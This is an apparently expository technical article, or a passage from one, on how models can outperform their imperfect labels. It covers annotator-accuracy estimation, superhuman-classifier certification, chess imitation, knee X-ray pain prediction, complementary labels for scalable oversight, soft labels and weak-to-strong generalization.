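1. Guess how accurate each annotator is. The version in *SkillAggregation* (2024), for questions with two answers, draws these guesses at random between 50% and 100%.
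2. For each item, use the guesses to work out how probable each possible true answer is. The probability of answer k is proportional to πₖ ∏ θₘ(zₘ | k), where πₖ is how common k is overall, zₘ is the label from annotator m, and θₘ(zₘ | k) is how often that annotator gives that label when the truth is k.
3. Use these probabilities to re-estimate each annotator's error rates. If an item is 80% likely to be a cat, it counts as 0.8 of a cat and 0.2 of something else.
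4. Repeat the second and third steps until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose three annotators independently label images that are equally often cats and dogs. Annotator A is right 90% of the time, and B and C are each right 60% of the time. If A labels an image "cat" and B and C label it "dog", the majority label is "dog", but the image is 80% likely to show a cat. The probability of getting these three labels is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144 if the image shows a cat and 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036 if it shows a dog.

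The accuracies can be worked out from how often the annotators agree. Here A agrees with each of the others 58% of the time, and B and C agree with each other 52% of the time. If two annotators have accuracies a and b and make independent mistakes, then

2 × (agreement rate) − 1 = (2a − 1)(2b − 1)

Three annotators give three such equations, which are enough to find the three accuracies if we know whether the annotators are all better or all worse than chance. The starting guesses are based on the assumption that they are better.

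According to *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019), the method's key assumption is that annotators' answers are independent once the true label is fixed. If C copied B, they would agree 100% of the time. The equations would then count their shared errors as correct answers, giving both of them an accuracy of 100% and A, who is by far the best, an accuracy of 58%.

*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), which covers language models as annotators, states that the method works better than majority voting when annotators have different weaknesses. In *BayesPath* (2026), a variant of the method identified the main mistakes of a model that classifies tissue slides, such as labeling heart tissue as muscle, without using true labels.

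Sometimes people disagree because they interpret the task differently. Chew and colleagues' equation separates errors due to the item, the annotator and the occasion. They add a fourth component, relational alignment, which means that some pairs of people consistently read things the same way. They looked for all four components in a set of 500 sentence pairs. Four annotators had decided whether the second sentence in each pair followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and had explained their choices. Two months later, the same annotators had judged everyone's labels and explanations, including their own, without knowing whose they were.

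The results depended on what counted as an error. When Chew and colleagues counted any departure from the consensus, items differed more than annotators did (standard deviations of 0.74 and 0.30 on their model's scale). When they counted only labels that annotators later rejected themselves, nearly all the difference was between annotators (1.19, against 0.05 for items). Some pairs of annotators also accepted each other's labels more often than their general strictness would predict. Chew and colleagues conclude that much of the disagreement on this task reflects stable differences in interpretation. Four annotators are a small sample, though, and the researchers accept that two people may agree because they share a bad shortcut.

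Averaging removes these differences of interpretation along with the slips. That helps only if the question has one right answer.

### Certifying a classifier without true labels

A test that uses the annotators' own labels marks a model wrong when it corrects them. In *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, Xu, Walder and Xu (2021) propose avoiding this by using only rates of agreement. They calculate an upper limit on the average annotator's accuracy and a lower limit on the model's. If the model's lower limit is above the annotators' upper limit, they call the model superhuman, meaning better than the average annotator.

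For the upper limit, note that two annotators agree whenever both are right. Suppose that one annotator's being right makes it no less likely that another is right. If their accuracies are a and b, they are then both right at least ab of the time, so they agree at least that often. Averaging over all pairs gives

average accuracy ≤ √(average agreement)

If annotators agree 64% of the time, the average annotator is right at most 80% of the time.

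The model's rate of agreement with the majority label is a lower limit on its accuracy. In this rate, a repeated majority mistake counts as right and a corrected one counts as wrong. Xu and colleagues assume that, where the majority is wrong, the model is more likely to give the right answer than any particular wrong one. It would then correct majority mistakes at least as often as it repeats them, so the rate would not overstate its accuracy.

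Xu and colleagues applied this to published results on judging whether one sentence follows from another, with 10,000 test items and five annotators for each. The average annotator could be right at most 90.4% of the time, and the model SemBERT agreed with the majority 91.9% of the time. After allowing for sampling error, they were over 99.9% confident that SemBERT was better. On classifying film reviews as positive or negative, the limit for people was 96.0% and the best model scored 97.1%, but the test set was smaller and their confidence that the model was better was at most 62%. With five grades of sentiment instead of two, no model exceeded the limit for people.

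Xu and colleagues checked both assumptions on images where the true answer was known, such as which colour appeared most often, and both held. But the models they tested had been trained on computer-generated images, apparently with correct labels, so they could not have learned the annotators' mistakes. A model trained on the annotators' labels could easily violate the second assumption.

Suppose annotators are always right on 70% of items, and on the other 30% each has an independent 60% chance of making the same mistake. The average annotator is right 82% of the time. With many annotators, the mistake is the most common label on the harder items, so a model that learns the most common label for every item is right only 70% of the time. This model agrees with the majority on every item, so the method's lower limit for its accuracy is 100%. Pairs of annotators agree 85.6% of the time, so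 the upper limit for the average annotator's accuracy is 92.5%. The method would rate the model as better than the average annotator when it is 12 points worse.

Xu and colleagues recommend collecting a small set of true labels where possible to check the assumptions, which again requires trusted labels. In the sentence task, if people's readings differ as much as Chew and colleagues found, many items may also have no single true label for SemBERT to predict.

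### Learning chess from weak players

Chess avoids most of these problems because game results show who plays better. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained networks to imitate weak players and then measured how well the networks played.

Such a network gives a probability to each possible continuation of the game, and a program draws one at random. A setting called temperature, written τ, controls how strongly the draw favours the more probable options. Usually, the program replaces each probability p with a value proportional to p^(1/τ). At τ = 1, the probabilities stay the same. At τ = 0.5, probabilities of 80% and 20% become 94% and 6%. As τ approaches zero, the program almost always picks the most probable option.

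Zhang and colleagues prove that an ideal imitator sampling at temperature τ = 1 cannot outperform the best player it learned from, assuming that every player is equally likely to supply the move in any position. Its chance of making each move is then the average of the players' chances, so its expected score is the average of theirs. At a low enough temperature, it outperforms the best player if always choosing its most probable move would.

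Suppose that in one position Anna plays the right move 40% of the time and blunders with her queen 60% of the time. Ben also plays the right move 40% of the time, but otherwise blunders with a rook. In their pooled games, the right move makes up 40% of the plays and each blunder 30%. At a low temperature, the imitator always plays the right move, even though both players usually blunder. If Anna and Ben favoured the same blunder, the imitator would always make it. So the right move is the most common one only if the players' mistakes are varied enough.

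Zhang and colleagues used games from Lichess, a free chess site that hosted about a billion games in the ten months they drew on. They trained one network only on games by players rated up to 1000, another on games by players rated up to 1300, and a third on games by players rated up to 1500. They gave the networks each game as a string of text, without a board, the rules or the players' ratings. To rate a network, they had it play 300 games against three levels of Stockfish, a strong chess program, and counted a game as lost if the network failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

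In tests at temperatures from 0.001 to 1.5, the networks surpassed the players they were trained on only at low temperatures. At 0.001, the network trained on players rated up to 1000 reached a rating of about 1450 to 1500, and the one trained on players rated up to 1300 reached about 1500. The network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players.

For the first of these networks, Zhang and colleagues also used Stockfish to judge its moves in 100 games against Stockfish's lowest level:

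| Temperature | Average chance of winning | Best move chosen | One of the five best moves chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 40.0% | 29.6% | 66.9% |
| 0.75 | 38.8% | 25.1% | 60.4% |
| 1.0 | 37.8% | 22.6% | 56.3% |

The average gain of about two percentage points comes mostly from a few positions where the lower temperature helps a lot, sometimes by more than five points. One would expect this if the network was avoiding the occasional blunders that lose weak players their games.

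Zhang and colleagues think the third network failed because stronger players' mistakes are less varied. They suggest that a player rated 1000 may resemble a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500 player does not resemble a 2000 player in the same way. In positions that occurred often enough to compare, moves were indeed less varied in the games of players up to 1500 than in the other two sets. But all the networks were the same size, and the two that improved both stopped at around 1500. A network of this size, playing without a board, may be unable to get much beyond 1500 whatever games it learns from. Training a larger network on the third set of games would help distinguish between the two explanations.

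Either way, the first two networks beat the players who supplied their labels. Zhang and colleagues attribute the gain to removing errors and say it is not evidence that a model can find solutions no human expert could devise. People still had to supply the games and find the right moves often enough for those moves to stand out.

### Are text predictors capped at human level?

Applied to language models, the plain claim is that a model trained to predict what people write can't give better answers than they do. Zhang and colleagues' proof supports this for a model that draws its answers at temperature τ = 1, but only if everyone is equally likely to answer every question. That condition usually doesn't hold, because people tend to write about what they know.

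Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, describes five ways an imitator could outperform the people it imitates. The first is removing noise, as the chess networks did. Xu and colleagues cite an early example, a 1970 study by Lewis Goldberg in which simple models that mimicked experts' predictions predicted new cases better than the experts did.

The second is specialisation. If one radiologist labels children's scans and another labels animals' scans, a model trained on both sets can outdo either radiologist overall. This works even at τ = 1, because each set of labels comes from someone who knows the subject. It fails when the people who know least about a subject write the most about it. For example, Cunningham says that a model asked about the traits of Virgos will answer like an astrologer.

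Interpolation means combining what different people know to answer a question that none of them could answer alone. Cunningham cites tests in which GPT-3, an early large language model, answered questions in Catalan fairly well, although only 0.02% of the words it was trained on were Catalan. He infers that it could give answers in Catalan that no Catalan speaker knew. The facts probably came from text in other languages, so people had supplied each part of an answer, but perhaps no one person knew all the parts.

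A model can also have better priors, or assumptions about what patterns to expect, than the people who wrote its training data. In a hypothetical example from Cunningham, astronomers have recorded many positions of Venus without noticing a cycle in them, and a model trained on the records might learn the cycle. If someone asked the model where Venus will be on 16 June, it might answer as the astronomers would, and be wrong. But if someone gave it the beginning of a record, "On June the 16th Venus was observed to be", it might continue with the right position, because what astronomers record depends partly on where Venus was. Cunningham did not know of a clear real example.

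The last mechanism is tacit knowledge, which people use to make judgements but cannot state. Someone may recognise a good summary without being able to write one. Cunningham describes work in which a model trained on people's ratings of summaries wrote summaries that people preferred to human-written ones 70% of the time. He adds that the comparison may be unfair, because the human writers may not have been aiming for what the raters wanted.

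Cunningham distinguishes four ways a model could beat people: it could do better than the average person, the average of everyone's answers, the best single person, or whoever is best on each question. Removing noise and combining specialists' knowledge can be enough for the first three. The chess networks, for example, play better than the best players in their training games. Cunningham argues that a model would need interpolation, better priors or tacit knowledge to beat whoever is best on each question.

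He also thinks some tasks have a cap. A sentence means what people take it to mean, so a model can't understand it better than everyone does, although it can be more consistent than any one reader. Cunningham cites Samuel Bowman on the other side of the general question. Bowman argued in 2023 that human performance is not an upper bound for language models, because they train on far more text than anyone could read and because further training on people's reactions can teach them helpful answers that nobody has demonstrated.

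In 2023, Cunningham looked for cases of language models outperforming people through imitation and found few clear ones. He noted that many tests used human labels as the correct answers, so they could not have shown a model outperforming people.

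## Adding a second kind of label: knee X-rays and specialists' partial answers

Voting cannot correct a mistake that all the annotators share, but a different kind of label may not contain it. *Machine learning for healthcare that matters* argues that training models to reproduce clinicians' judgements treats the clinicians' performance as an upper limit, and recommends training on outcomes such as death or on patients' own reports. Its example is Pierson and colleagues' 2021 study of knee X-rays.

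### The grade and the pain

Osteoarthritis of the knee affects roughly one in ten Americans over 60. Radiologists rate its severity on an X-ray with the Kellgren–Lawrence grade, which runs from 0 to 4. Black patients report more knee pain than white patients, and most of the difference remains when researchers compare patients with the same grade. The extra pain may come from outside the knee, for instance from stress, or from knee damage that the grade doesn't count. The grade might miss such damage because doctors developed it decades ago on white British patients. The cause matters for treatment, because surgery might help with knee damage but not with stress.

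The researchers used data from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, an American study of people aged 45 to 79 who had knee osteoarthritis or were at high risk of it. The study had collected X-rays, radiologists' grades, and a questionnaire that gives each knee a pain score from 0 (worst) to 100 (no pain). Each observation was one knee at one visit. The researchers trained a network on 25,049 observations from 2,877 patients and tested it on 11,320 observations from 1,295 other patients, 16% of whom were Black.

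The network had already learned to classify everyday photographs. For each observation, training then minimised

(pain − predicted pain)² + λ Σⱼ (featureⱼ − predicted featureⱼ)²

The features were the grade and 18 other things radiologists record, such as bone spurs, and λ set their weight. The researchers kept the radiologists' labels as a secondary target, to steer the network towards medically meaningful features, and chose between versions of the network using only their error in predicting pain.

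To measure how much of the racial gap each measure accounts for, they estimated the gap between Black and other patients with the same severity. It was 10.6 points with no adjustment, 9.7 among patients with the same grade, and 6.1 among patients with the same predicted pain. They did the same for income and education:

| Groups compared | Gap in pain score | Share the grade accounts for | Share the network's score accounts for |
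|---|---|---|---|
| Black and other patients | 10.6 | 9% | 43% |
| Lower and higher income | 4.2 | 16% | 32% |
| Without and with a college degree | 5.3 | 8% | 30% |

The 43% estimate has a wide margin of error, from 33% to 56%. *Machine learning for healthcare that matters* overstates the result by calling the racial disparity "eliminated", since more than half of it remained. Individual pain also stayed hard to predict. The network's score explained 16% of the variation in pain between knees, compared with 10% for the grade.

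More graded X-rays would not have eliminated the difference. When the researchers trained the same kind of network to predict the grade, it reproduced the grade closely (explaining 87% of its variation), so it would have missed most of what the grade misses. The X-rays already contained the extra information, but the network had to be trained on the patients' answers to find it.

### Was the network reading the knee?

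If nothing in an X-ray shows which patients are under stress, the effect of stress averages out, as random errors do. But the network will use anything visible that is correlated with pain. If it can recognise a patient's race from an X-ray, it can lower its error by predicting more pain for Black patients, whatever state their knees are in.

The researchers checked for this in several ways. The score still predicted pain after they adjusted for race, income group and education, though its coefficient fell from 0.94 to 0.83. It also predicted pain better than the grade did within each racial and socioeconomic group. When they cut the score into five levels matching the grade's in size, the two agreed only 49% of the time, so the score was not just a finer version of the grade. The radiologists' 19 features together did not account for its predictive power either. For the 22% of observations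 with an MRI scan, the score explained 20% of the variation in pain, compared with 14% for radiologists' readings of the scan.

These checks are good evidence that the network picked up something about knees that radiologists do not record, but weaker evidence about the 43%. Suppose the network read each knee correctly and then subtracted five points from the score of every patient it identified as Black. The ranking of patients within each racial group would not change, so the score would still pass the checks on race. But it would shrink the racial gap without measuring anything more about the knee.

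In another experiment, they trained a network on data with no Black patients, so it could not have learned such a deduction from Black patients' pain scores. It still accounted for about a fifth of the racial gap, 2.3 times as much as the grade did. Networks trained on equally large but racially mixed groups averaged 4.9 times as much as the grade. The researchers conclude that diverse training data helped, presumably because some painful features are more common in Black patients' knees. But recognising race would produce the same increase, so the evidence that the networks detected painful features is stronger for the first fifth of the gap than for the additional share.

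In a separate study of the same X-ray collection, *An Algorithmic Approach to Understanding Osteoarthritic Knee Pain*, Hill, Byrum and colleagues (2023) cropped each image to a small square around one knee, partly to remove markings particular to one clinic. Their network explained 14% of the variation in pain. It also identified 56% of the 710 test knees that radiologists had graded 0 but whose owners reported substantial pain. However, at a similar threshold it caught 62% of all painful knees and flagged 39% of the others, which makes the 56% less impressive. The pain labels were also noisy, since a patient's score has to change by at least 20 points before the change clearly exceeds measurement error. They did not test the racial gap.

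Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024), two of whom were on that team, showed how easily such a network's results can mislead. They trained networks on the same collection to predict whether patients avoided beer or refried beans, and the predictions were surprisingly accurate. Knee X-rays don't show what patients eat or drink, so the networks must have used other patterns in the data that were correlated with diet. Healthcare in Europe, a medical news site, quotes Hill as saying that the problem goes beyond clues to race or gender, and that a network could learn to identify the year an X-ray was taken.

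Pain, unlike a taste for beans, has a plausible cause in the knee, but accuracy alone cannot distinguish the two cases. Pierson's team had partly anticipated this problem by training on four of the study's five sites and testing on the fifth. Averaged over the five sites, the score accounted for 31% of the racial gap, against 7% for the grade. Quirks of a single site are therefore an unlikely explanation, but quirks shared by all five remain possible. A test on patients from outside the Osteoarthritis Initiative would be more convincing.

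### Specialists who can only rule answers out

The patients in the knee study could report their own pain. Sometimes no one person can give the whole answer, but several people can each give part of it. A cardiologist, for example, may be sure that a patient's illness isn't a heart problem without knowing what it is. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) proposes using such partial answers to test and improve AI systems on tasks too broad for any one expert.

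In this scheme, each question has K options, and each option belongs to one specialist's field. A program picks a specialist at random and asks them whether the option in their field is correct. A "yes" gives an ordinary label, which names the right option, and a "no" gives a complementary label, which names a wrong one. Because the program picks the specialist at random, a complementary label is equally likely to name any of the K − 1 wrong options.

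This makes it possible to estimate a system's accuracy, A, without knowing any right answers. A correct answer never matches the ruled-out option. A wrong answer matches it one time in K − 1. If m is the share of the system's answers that match the ruled-out option, then on average m = (1 − A)/(K − 1), which gives the estimate

A = 1 − (K − 1)m

Suppose a system answers 300 questions with four options each, and 24 of its answers match the ruled-out option. Then m is 0.08 and the estimated accuracy is 1 − 3 × 0.08 = 76%. On another 100 questions with ordinary labels, the system gets 80 right, which gives an estimate of 80%. Yin and colleagues combine the two estimates by giving more weight to the one with the smaller variance:

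- The variance of the ordinary estimate is 0.8 × 0.2 / 100 = 0.0016.
- The variance of the complementary estimate is 3² × 0.92 × 0.08 / 300 = 0.0022.
- The ordinary estimate therefore gets a weight of 0.0022 / (0.0016 + 0.0022) = 0.58.
- The combined estimate is 0.58 × 80% + 0.42 × 76% = 78.3%.

The standard error falls from 4 percentage points with the ordinary labels alone to 3 with both.

Complementary labels are weak evidence, and they get weaker as the number of options grows. If a system has accuracy A on questions with K options, it takes 1 + (K − 2)/A complementary labels to match the precision of one ordinary label. That is 3.5 labels for a system that is 80% accurate on four-option questions, and 71 for one that is 20% accurate on sixteen-option questions.

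The specialist must also be chosen at random. Suppose a system is right 70% of the time and otherwise always gives the same plausible wrong answer. If annotators instead choose which option to rule out, and always pick an obviously wrong one, the system's answers will never match it and its estimated accuracy will be 100%.

### How well the estimates worked

Yin and colleagues tested the method on multiple-choice benchmarks with known answers, using small OpenAI models. They generated the complementary labels from the answer keys rather than collecting them from specialists. The table gives estimated accuracies in per cent, with the standard error of a typical run. The combined estimate uses the ordinary labels and K − 1 times as many complementary ones.

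| Benchmark | 300 ordinary labels | 300 complementary labels | Combined | Accuracy on the full set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (ten options) | 78.3 ± 2.4 | 77.0 ± 8.0 | 78.0 ± 1.8 | 78.0 |
| MedQA (medical exams) | 92.9 ± 1.5 | 92.7 ± 2.7 | 91.9 ± 1.1 | 92.7 |
| GPQA (science; 120 labels of each kind) | 64.2 ± 4.4 | 59.2 ± 9.4 | 65.1 ± 3.3 | 59.5 |
| MATH | 47.6 ± 2.9 | 48.4 ± 7.7 | 44.9 ± 2.4 | 44.2 |
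| MATH, with written reasoning | 84.9 ± 2.1 | 80.4 ± 5.0 | 83.9 ± 1.6 | 83.9 |

The combined estimate was off by 1.4 points on average, compared with 1.9 for the ordinary labels alone, although it was worse on MedQA and GPQA. It also used several times as many labels, so the comparison favours it unless a "no" is much easier to get than a full answer. The method worked poorly when a model had to sort Japanese companies into sixteen industries from their financial reports. With the original 496 reports, complementary labels alone gave an estimated accuracy of 11%, with a standard error of 16 points.

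They also used complementary labels to guide two search programs, ADAS and AFlow, which tried different ways of chaining a language model's steps together and kept those that scored well on the labels. The resulting systems beat hand-designed ones on GPQA, a version of MATH, and a set of medical abstracts sorted by disease. On the abstracts, they reached 67.8% and 68.9%.

Those figures are slightly inflated, because Yin and colleagues ran each search with both the raw score (the share of answers that avoid the ruled-out option) and the corrected estimate of accuracy, and reported the better result. The choice made a large difference for ADAS, which reached 47.2% on GPQA with the raw score and 42.4% with the corrected one. They attribute this to the correction magnifying noise, but the correction is a straight-line function of the raw score, so it never changes which of two systems scores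 higher on the same labels. The difference must come from how the search programs respond to the size of a score, or from chance.

### Labels that give probabilities

A single label can also discard much of what its annotator knows. Soft labels, which give each class a probability, keep more of it.

Sucholutsky and colleagues measured the difference by counting comparisons of the form "x is closer to y than to z", each worth at most one bit. With n labelled images and k classes,

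single labels give n(k − 1) + n²(1 − 1/k) comparisons

soft labels give kn(k + n − 2)/2 comparisons

For ten images and ten classes, single labels provide 180 of the 3,420 possible comparisons, and soft labels provide 900. Soft labels provide more because they rank all the classes, while a single label only separates the chosen class from the rest.

With k classes, soft labels yield about k/2 times as many comparisons as single labels. Sucholutsky and colleagues assume that they also cost about k times as much, since the annotator has to consider every class. In their simulations, soft labels were about as good a choice as single labels, or better, when there were few images or few classes. As both numbers grew, single labels became the better choice for anyone who cared mainly about cost. Asking annotators for the probabilities of only the few most likely classes was often better value than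 either.

They then trained image classifiers on small sets of photographs in ten classes. The scores below are penalties, so lower is better, and pure guessing would score about 2.30.

| Labels | 80 images per class | 8 images per class |
|---|---|---|
| Single labels | 1.80 | 2.20 |
| Averages of about 50 people's single labels | 1.67 | 2.15 |
| Probabilities for the top two classes on 1,000 images, single labels on the rest | 1.68 | 2.15 |
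| A slider rating for every class | 1.70 | 2.12 |
| Single labels with about 20% spread evenly over the other classes | 1.71 | 2.13 |

The averages took over 500,000 judgements and the top-two labels about 20,000, yet the two did almost equally well. The labels in the last row used no extra human judgement and did nearly as well as the slider ratings, which also took over 500,000 judgements, so most of the benefit in this test came from making the labels less extreme. The details that people added seem to have mattered more on unfamiliar images, since the advantage of soft labels over single ones grew as the test photographs became less like the training photographs.

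### Answers that no contributor knew

Suppose a patient has one of four equally likely diseases, one each of the heart, lungs, nerves and glands. A cardiologist, a lung specialist and a neurologist each rule out the disease in their own field. The patient must have the gland disease, although none of the three specialists could have diagnosed it alone. Identifying one disease out of four takes 2 bits of information. The cardiologist's "no" leaves three diseases and supplies 0.42 bits, the lung specialist's leaves two and supplies 0.58, and the neurologist's leaves one and supplies 1.

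A model can get the same benefit even if each patient sees only one specialist. Across many patients with similar symptoms, the specialists will together rule out every disease except the right one. A model that treats similar patients alike can therefore learn a diagnosis that appears on none of its labels. This improves on every annotator and does not depend on cancelling random errors.

But elimination depends on distinctions that people had already drawn. Somebody had to list the four diseases, and each specialist had to recognise one of them. If the patient has a fifth disease, three truthful answers lead to a false diagnosis, and more answers of the same kind won't reveal it. Elimination is also fragile. If each specialist is independently right 95% of the time, all three are right only 86% of the time, and there are no extra answers to outweigh a mistake.

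The knee network relied less on distinctions people had already made. Patients had rated their pain and radiologists had graded the knees, but nobody had identified which knees look painful. The network learned to do that from the images and the patients' scores, and its output is still a score on the patients' scale. Neither group of researchers could say which features of the knee it uses, so radiologists cannot yet learn to see them.

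## A strong language model trained on a weaker model's labels

A pretrained language model has learned more before training on labels than the knee network had. It may already have learned most of what a task requires, and flawed labels might be enough to get it to use what it learned.

Companies that train AI assistants rely on reinforcement learning from human feedback, but if a future model writes a million lines of code, people won't be able to judge reliably whether the code is safe. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) asked in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* what would happen if people trained such a model on their judgements anyway. Nobody can test this directly, because the test would need a model that outperforms people and someone able to mark its answers. The researchers instead used a small model in place of the human supervisor and a large model in place of the superhuman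 model. They had correct labels for every task, so they could measure how far the large model outperformed its supervisor.

### A small model in place of a person

The experiment has three steps:

1. Fine-tune a small pretrained model on correct labels, which means continuing its training on one particular task. This model is the weak supervisor. It then labels new examples and gets some of them wrong.
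2. Fine-tune a large pretrained model, the student, on the supervisor's labels alone.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its accuracy serves as the ceiling.

Burns and colleagues summarise the result as the performance gap recovered:

performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor is 60% accurate, the student 70% and the ceiling 80%, the student has recovered (70 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.5, or half the gap. A student that copies its supervisor perfectly scores 0, and one that reaches the ceiling scores 1.

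The models all came from the GPT-4 family. The largest used about ten million times as much computing power in pretraining as the smallest.

| Task | What the model had to do | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks | Answer yes-or-no questions, for example about science, ethics or the sentiment of a text | More than 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often above 50% for the largest students |
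| Chess puzzles | Find the best move | Close to zero with the weakest supervisors, and sometimes above 40% when supervisor and student were similar in size |
| Reward modelling | Predict which of two chatbot responses a person preferred | Usually about 10%, and almost never above 20% |

The students outperformed their supervisors in nearly every setting. Larger students recovered more of the gap on the language tasks, but in chess, larger students with the same supervisor recovered less. Some chess students with very weak supervisors did worse than the same model without fine-tuning. The pretraining data had included games by players rated 1800 or higher, and the model could already solve some of the puzzles before fine-tuning.

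Reward modelling is the task closest to how companies train assistants, and it had the poorest results. Burns and colleagues suspected that pretrained models do not readily represent which response people would prefer. They first trained the student to predict the text of the conversations, both good and bad, without showing it the human ratings. This raised the gap recovered by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points, even when measured against a ceiling model with the same extra training. For chess, results improved when a small model supervised a slightly larger one, which then supervised the next. The same method helped only a little on language tasks and not at all on reward modelling.

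### Letting the student disagree

Ordinary fine-tuning penalises the student for every departure from the supervisor's labels, including the wrong ones. To counter this, Burns and colleagues added an auxiliary confidence loss, which makes the student aim partly at its own answers. On the yes-or-no tasks, the target for each example becomes

target = (1 − α) × supervisor's probability + α × student's rounded answer

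The rounded answer is 1 if the student's probability of "yes" is above a cut-off and 0 if below. Over the first fifth of training, the weight α rises from zero to 0.75 for the largest students and to 0.5 for the others.

Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.3 and the student gives it 0.8, which is above the cut-off and so is counted as 1. With α at 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825. Ordinary fine-tuning would pull the student's probability down towards 0.3, but the new target raises it slightly. The method helps if the student's confident answers are mostly right, but it would reinforce them even if they were wrong.

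With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median share of the performance gap that the student recovered on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. When the student was small, the confidence loss did slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning.

The researchers supplied information that the formula doesn't show. The cut-off moves so that exactly half the examples in each batch count as "yes", which works because the researchers had balanced the two classes. They also checked their methods against correct labels during development, although they held out GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks. None of their methods worked on every task, and researchers have since used AI agents to search for better ones.

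### Errors that the student cannot copy

If a student had unlimited data and fitted its labels perfectly, it would reproduce the supervisor's answers, including the mistakes. Theories of weak-to-strong generalization therefore have to explain what keeps the student from fitting perfectly, and why the imperfect fit leaves out more of the supervisor's mistakes than of its correct answers.

One family of theories ties the gain to the misfit, meaning how far the student still disagrees with its supervisor after training. Charikar and colleagues introduced this analysis in 2024, and a small geometric example shows the idea. Let each point on a plane stand for a possible model, and let squared distance stand for average squared error. The truth is at (0, 0) and the supervisor is at (3, 4), so the supervisor's error is 9 + 16 = 25. Suppose the student can only be somewhere on the horizontal axis.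 The closest it can get to the supervisor is (3, 0), where its own error is 9. The misfit is 16, and

student's error = supervisor's error − misfit

by Pythagoras' theorem. The student has copied the part of the error that lies along its axis and lost the part that does not.

This argument assumes that the student can represent the truth, which here means that the truth lies on the axis. It also assumes that the student gets as close to its supervisor as it can, and that the functions it can represent form a convex set, meaning that the average of any two of them is also in the set. If the axis is replaced with a general convex set, the student's error is at most the supervisor's error minus the misfit. Classifiers built from neural networks usually violate the convexity assumption.

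Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, drop the assumptions about convexity and about the student being able to represent the truth. Instead, they average over the randomness in how both models were trained. Their inequality is

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit + ε

where ε depends on how close the student is to a kind of average supervisor. Imagine all the supervisors that could have led to this particular student. If the student's predictions match the average of theirs, ε is zero and the student is better by at least the misfit. In a worked example with a simple regression model, a large enough student approaches this condition.

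The mechanism resembles voting, so it removes errors that arise by chance in one supervisor's training but not errors that all the possible supervisors share. Disagreement also isn't enough by itself, because a student that answered at random would often disagree with its supervisor but would also have a large ε. For the loss that most classifiers use, the theory favours students that make confident predictions, which fits the success of the confidence loss.

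Experiments by Burns and colleagues support the view that a student's improvement over its labels depends on the kind of errors they contain. In a simplified test on science questions, they compared two sets of labels with the same accuracy. The student became much more accurate than its labels when the mistakes were random flips, but gained little when it could reproduce the supervisor's mistakes exactly. With real supervisors, larger students copied fewer of the mistakes than smaller students did, even though a larger model can in principle fit more complicated patterns. They still copied some, and copied more as training went on. Stopping at the best point would have recovered about 15 percentage points more of the performance gap on the language tasks than training to the end, but finding that point requires correct labels.

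### A student with no advantage over its teacher

The student doesn't need to be the stronger model. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) studies a teacher and a student that are both linear models with the same input features. Both are trained by the same rule, which selects the formula with the smallest coefficients among those that fit the training labels exactly. The teacher learns from true answers with random noise added, and the student learns only from the teacher's predictions on m new inputs.

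Suppose the teacher estimates house prices with a formula that contains a large, correct effect of floor area and a small, false effect of door colour. Floor area varies far more than anything else in the data, so the student can learn its effect from a moderate number of the teacher's estimates. The same estimates contain little information about the effect of door colour, and the student's preference for small coefficients keeps that effect near zero. With very few estimates, the student misjudges even the effect of floor area. With as many estimates as there are coefficients, it recovers the teacher's formula exactly, including the false effect of door colour.

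Zeinalpour and Najafi prove exactly which values of m make the student do better on average. They assume that the variation in the data falls off regularly from the strongest features to the weakest. The student may improve for every m below the number of coefficients, within one interval, or within two separate intervals, depending on how steeply the variation falls and how noisy the teacher's labels were.

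The uneven variation does much of the work. If all p features varied equally, the student would keep a random share m/p of the teacher's formula, and its expected error would be

(1 − m/p) × B + (m/p) × E

where E is the teacher's error and B is the error of a model that always answers zero. For m below p, this is less than E only if B is less than E, so the student could beat only a teacher that was worse than useless.

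Language models may behave similarly. Zeinalpour and Najafi cite a large 2025 study by Busbridge and colleagues, in which adding examples labelled by the teacher eventually removed the gain. In Zeinalpour and Najafi's own linear setting, the student has no information that the teacher lacked. It improves by losing some of the teacher's noise, helped by a bias toward small coefficients that both models share and that happens to suit the data.

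### Learning a cue that the teacher cannot use

A student can also learn something that its teacher cannot learn. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) analyses artificial images that contain an easy cue, a hard cue or both, and compares the two cues to a dog's face and its tail.

The hard cue comes in two opposite forms, as if a dog's tail could be lighter or darker than the background. The teacher is a linear model, which adds up weighted evidence. If a light tail counts as evidence for "dog", a dark tail must count equally against it. So on images with only a tail, the teacher is right half the time, whatever its weights. The student is a small nonlinear network that can treat both forms as evidence for "dog".

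When an image shows both a face and a tail, the teacher labels it correctly because it recognises the face. The student sees many such images, in which tails appear alongside correct labels, and learns to recognise tails too. It can then classify images where a tail is the only cue, which the teacher labelled by guessing. Oh and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the student can reach almost zero error on new images while still disagreeing with many of its training labels. In their experiments, training the student until it fitted every label brought its error back close to the teacher's.

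The proof requires that images with both cues be common compared with images that have only the hard cue. Otherwise, the teacher would be guessing the labels for too many of the images with the hard cue. The proof also covers only a very simple kind of image and network. Still, the student starts from random weights, so it learns to use the hard cue from the images themselves rather than from pretraining. The labels only have to be right often enough on images with both cues.

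### Labels that point to a feature the student already has

For language models, Burns and colleagues instead suggest that the strong model already represents the task, and the weak labels only need to elicit it.

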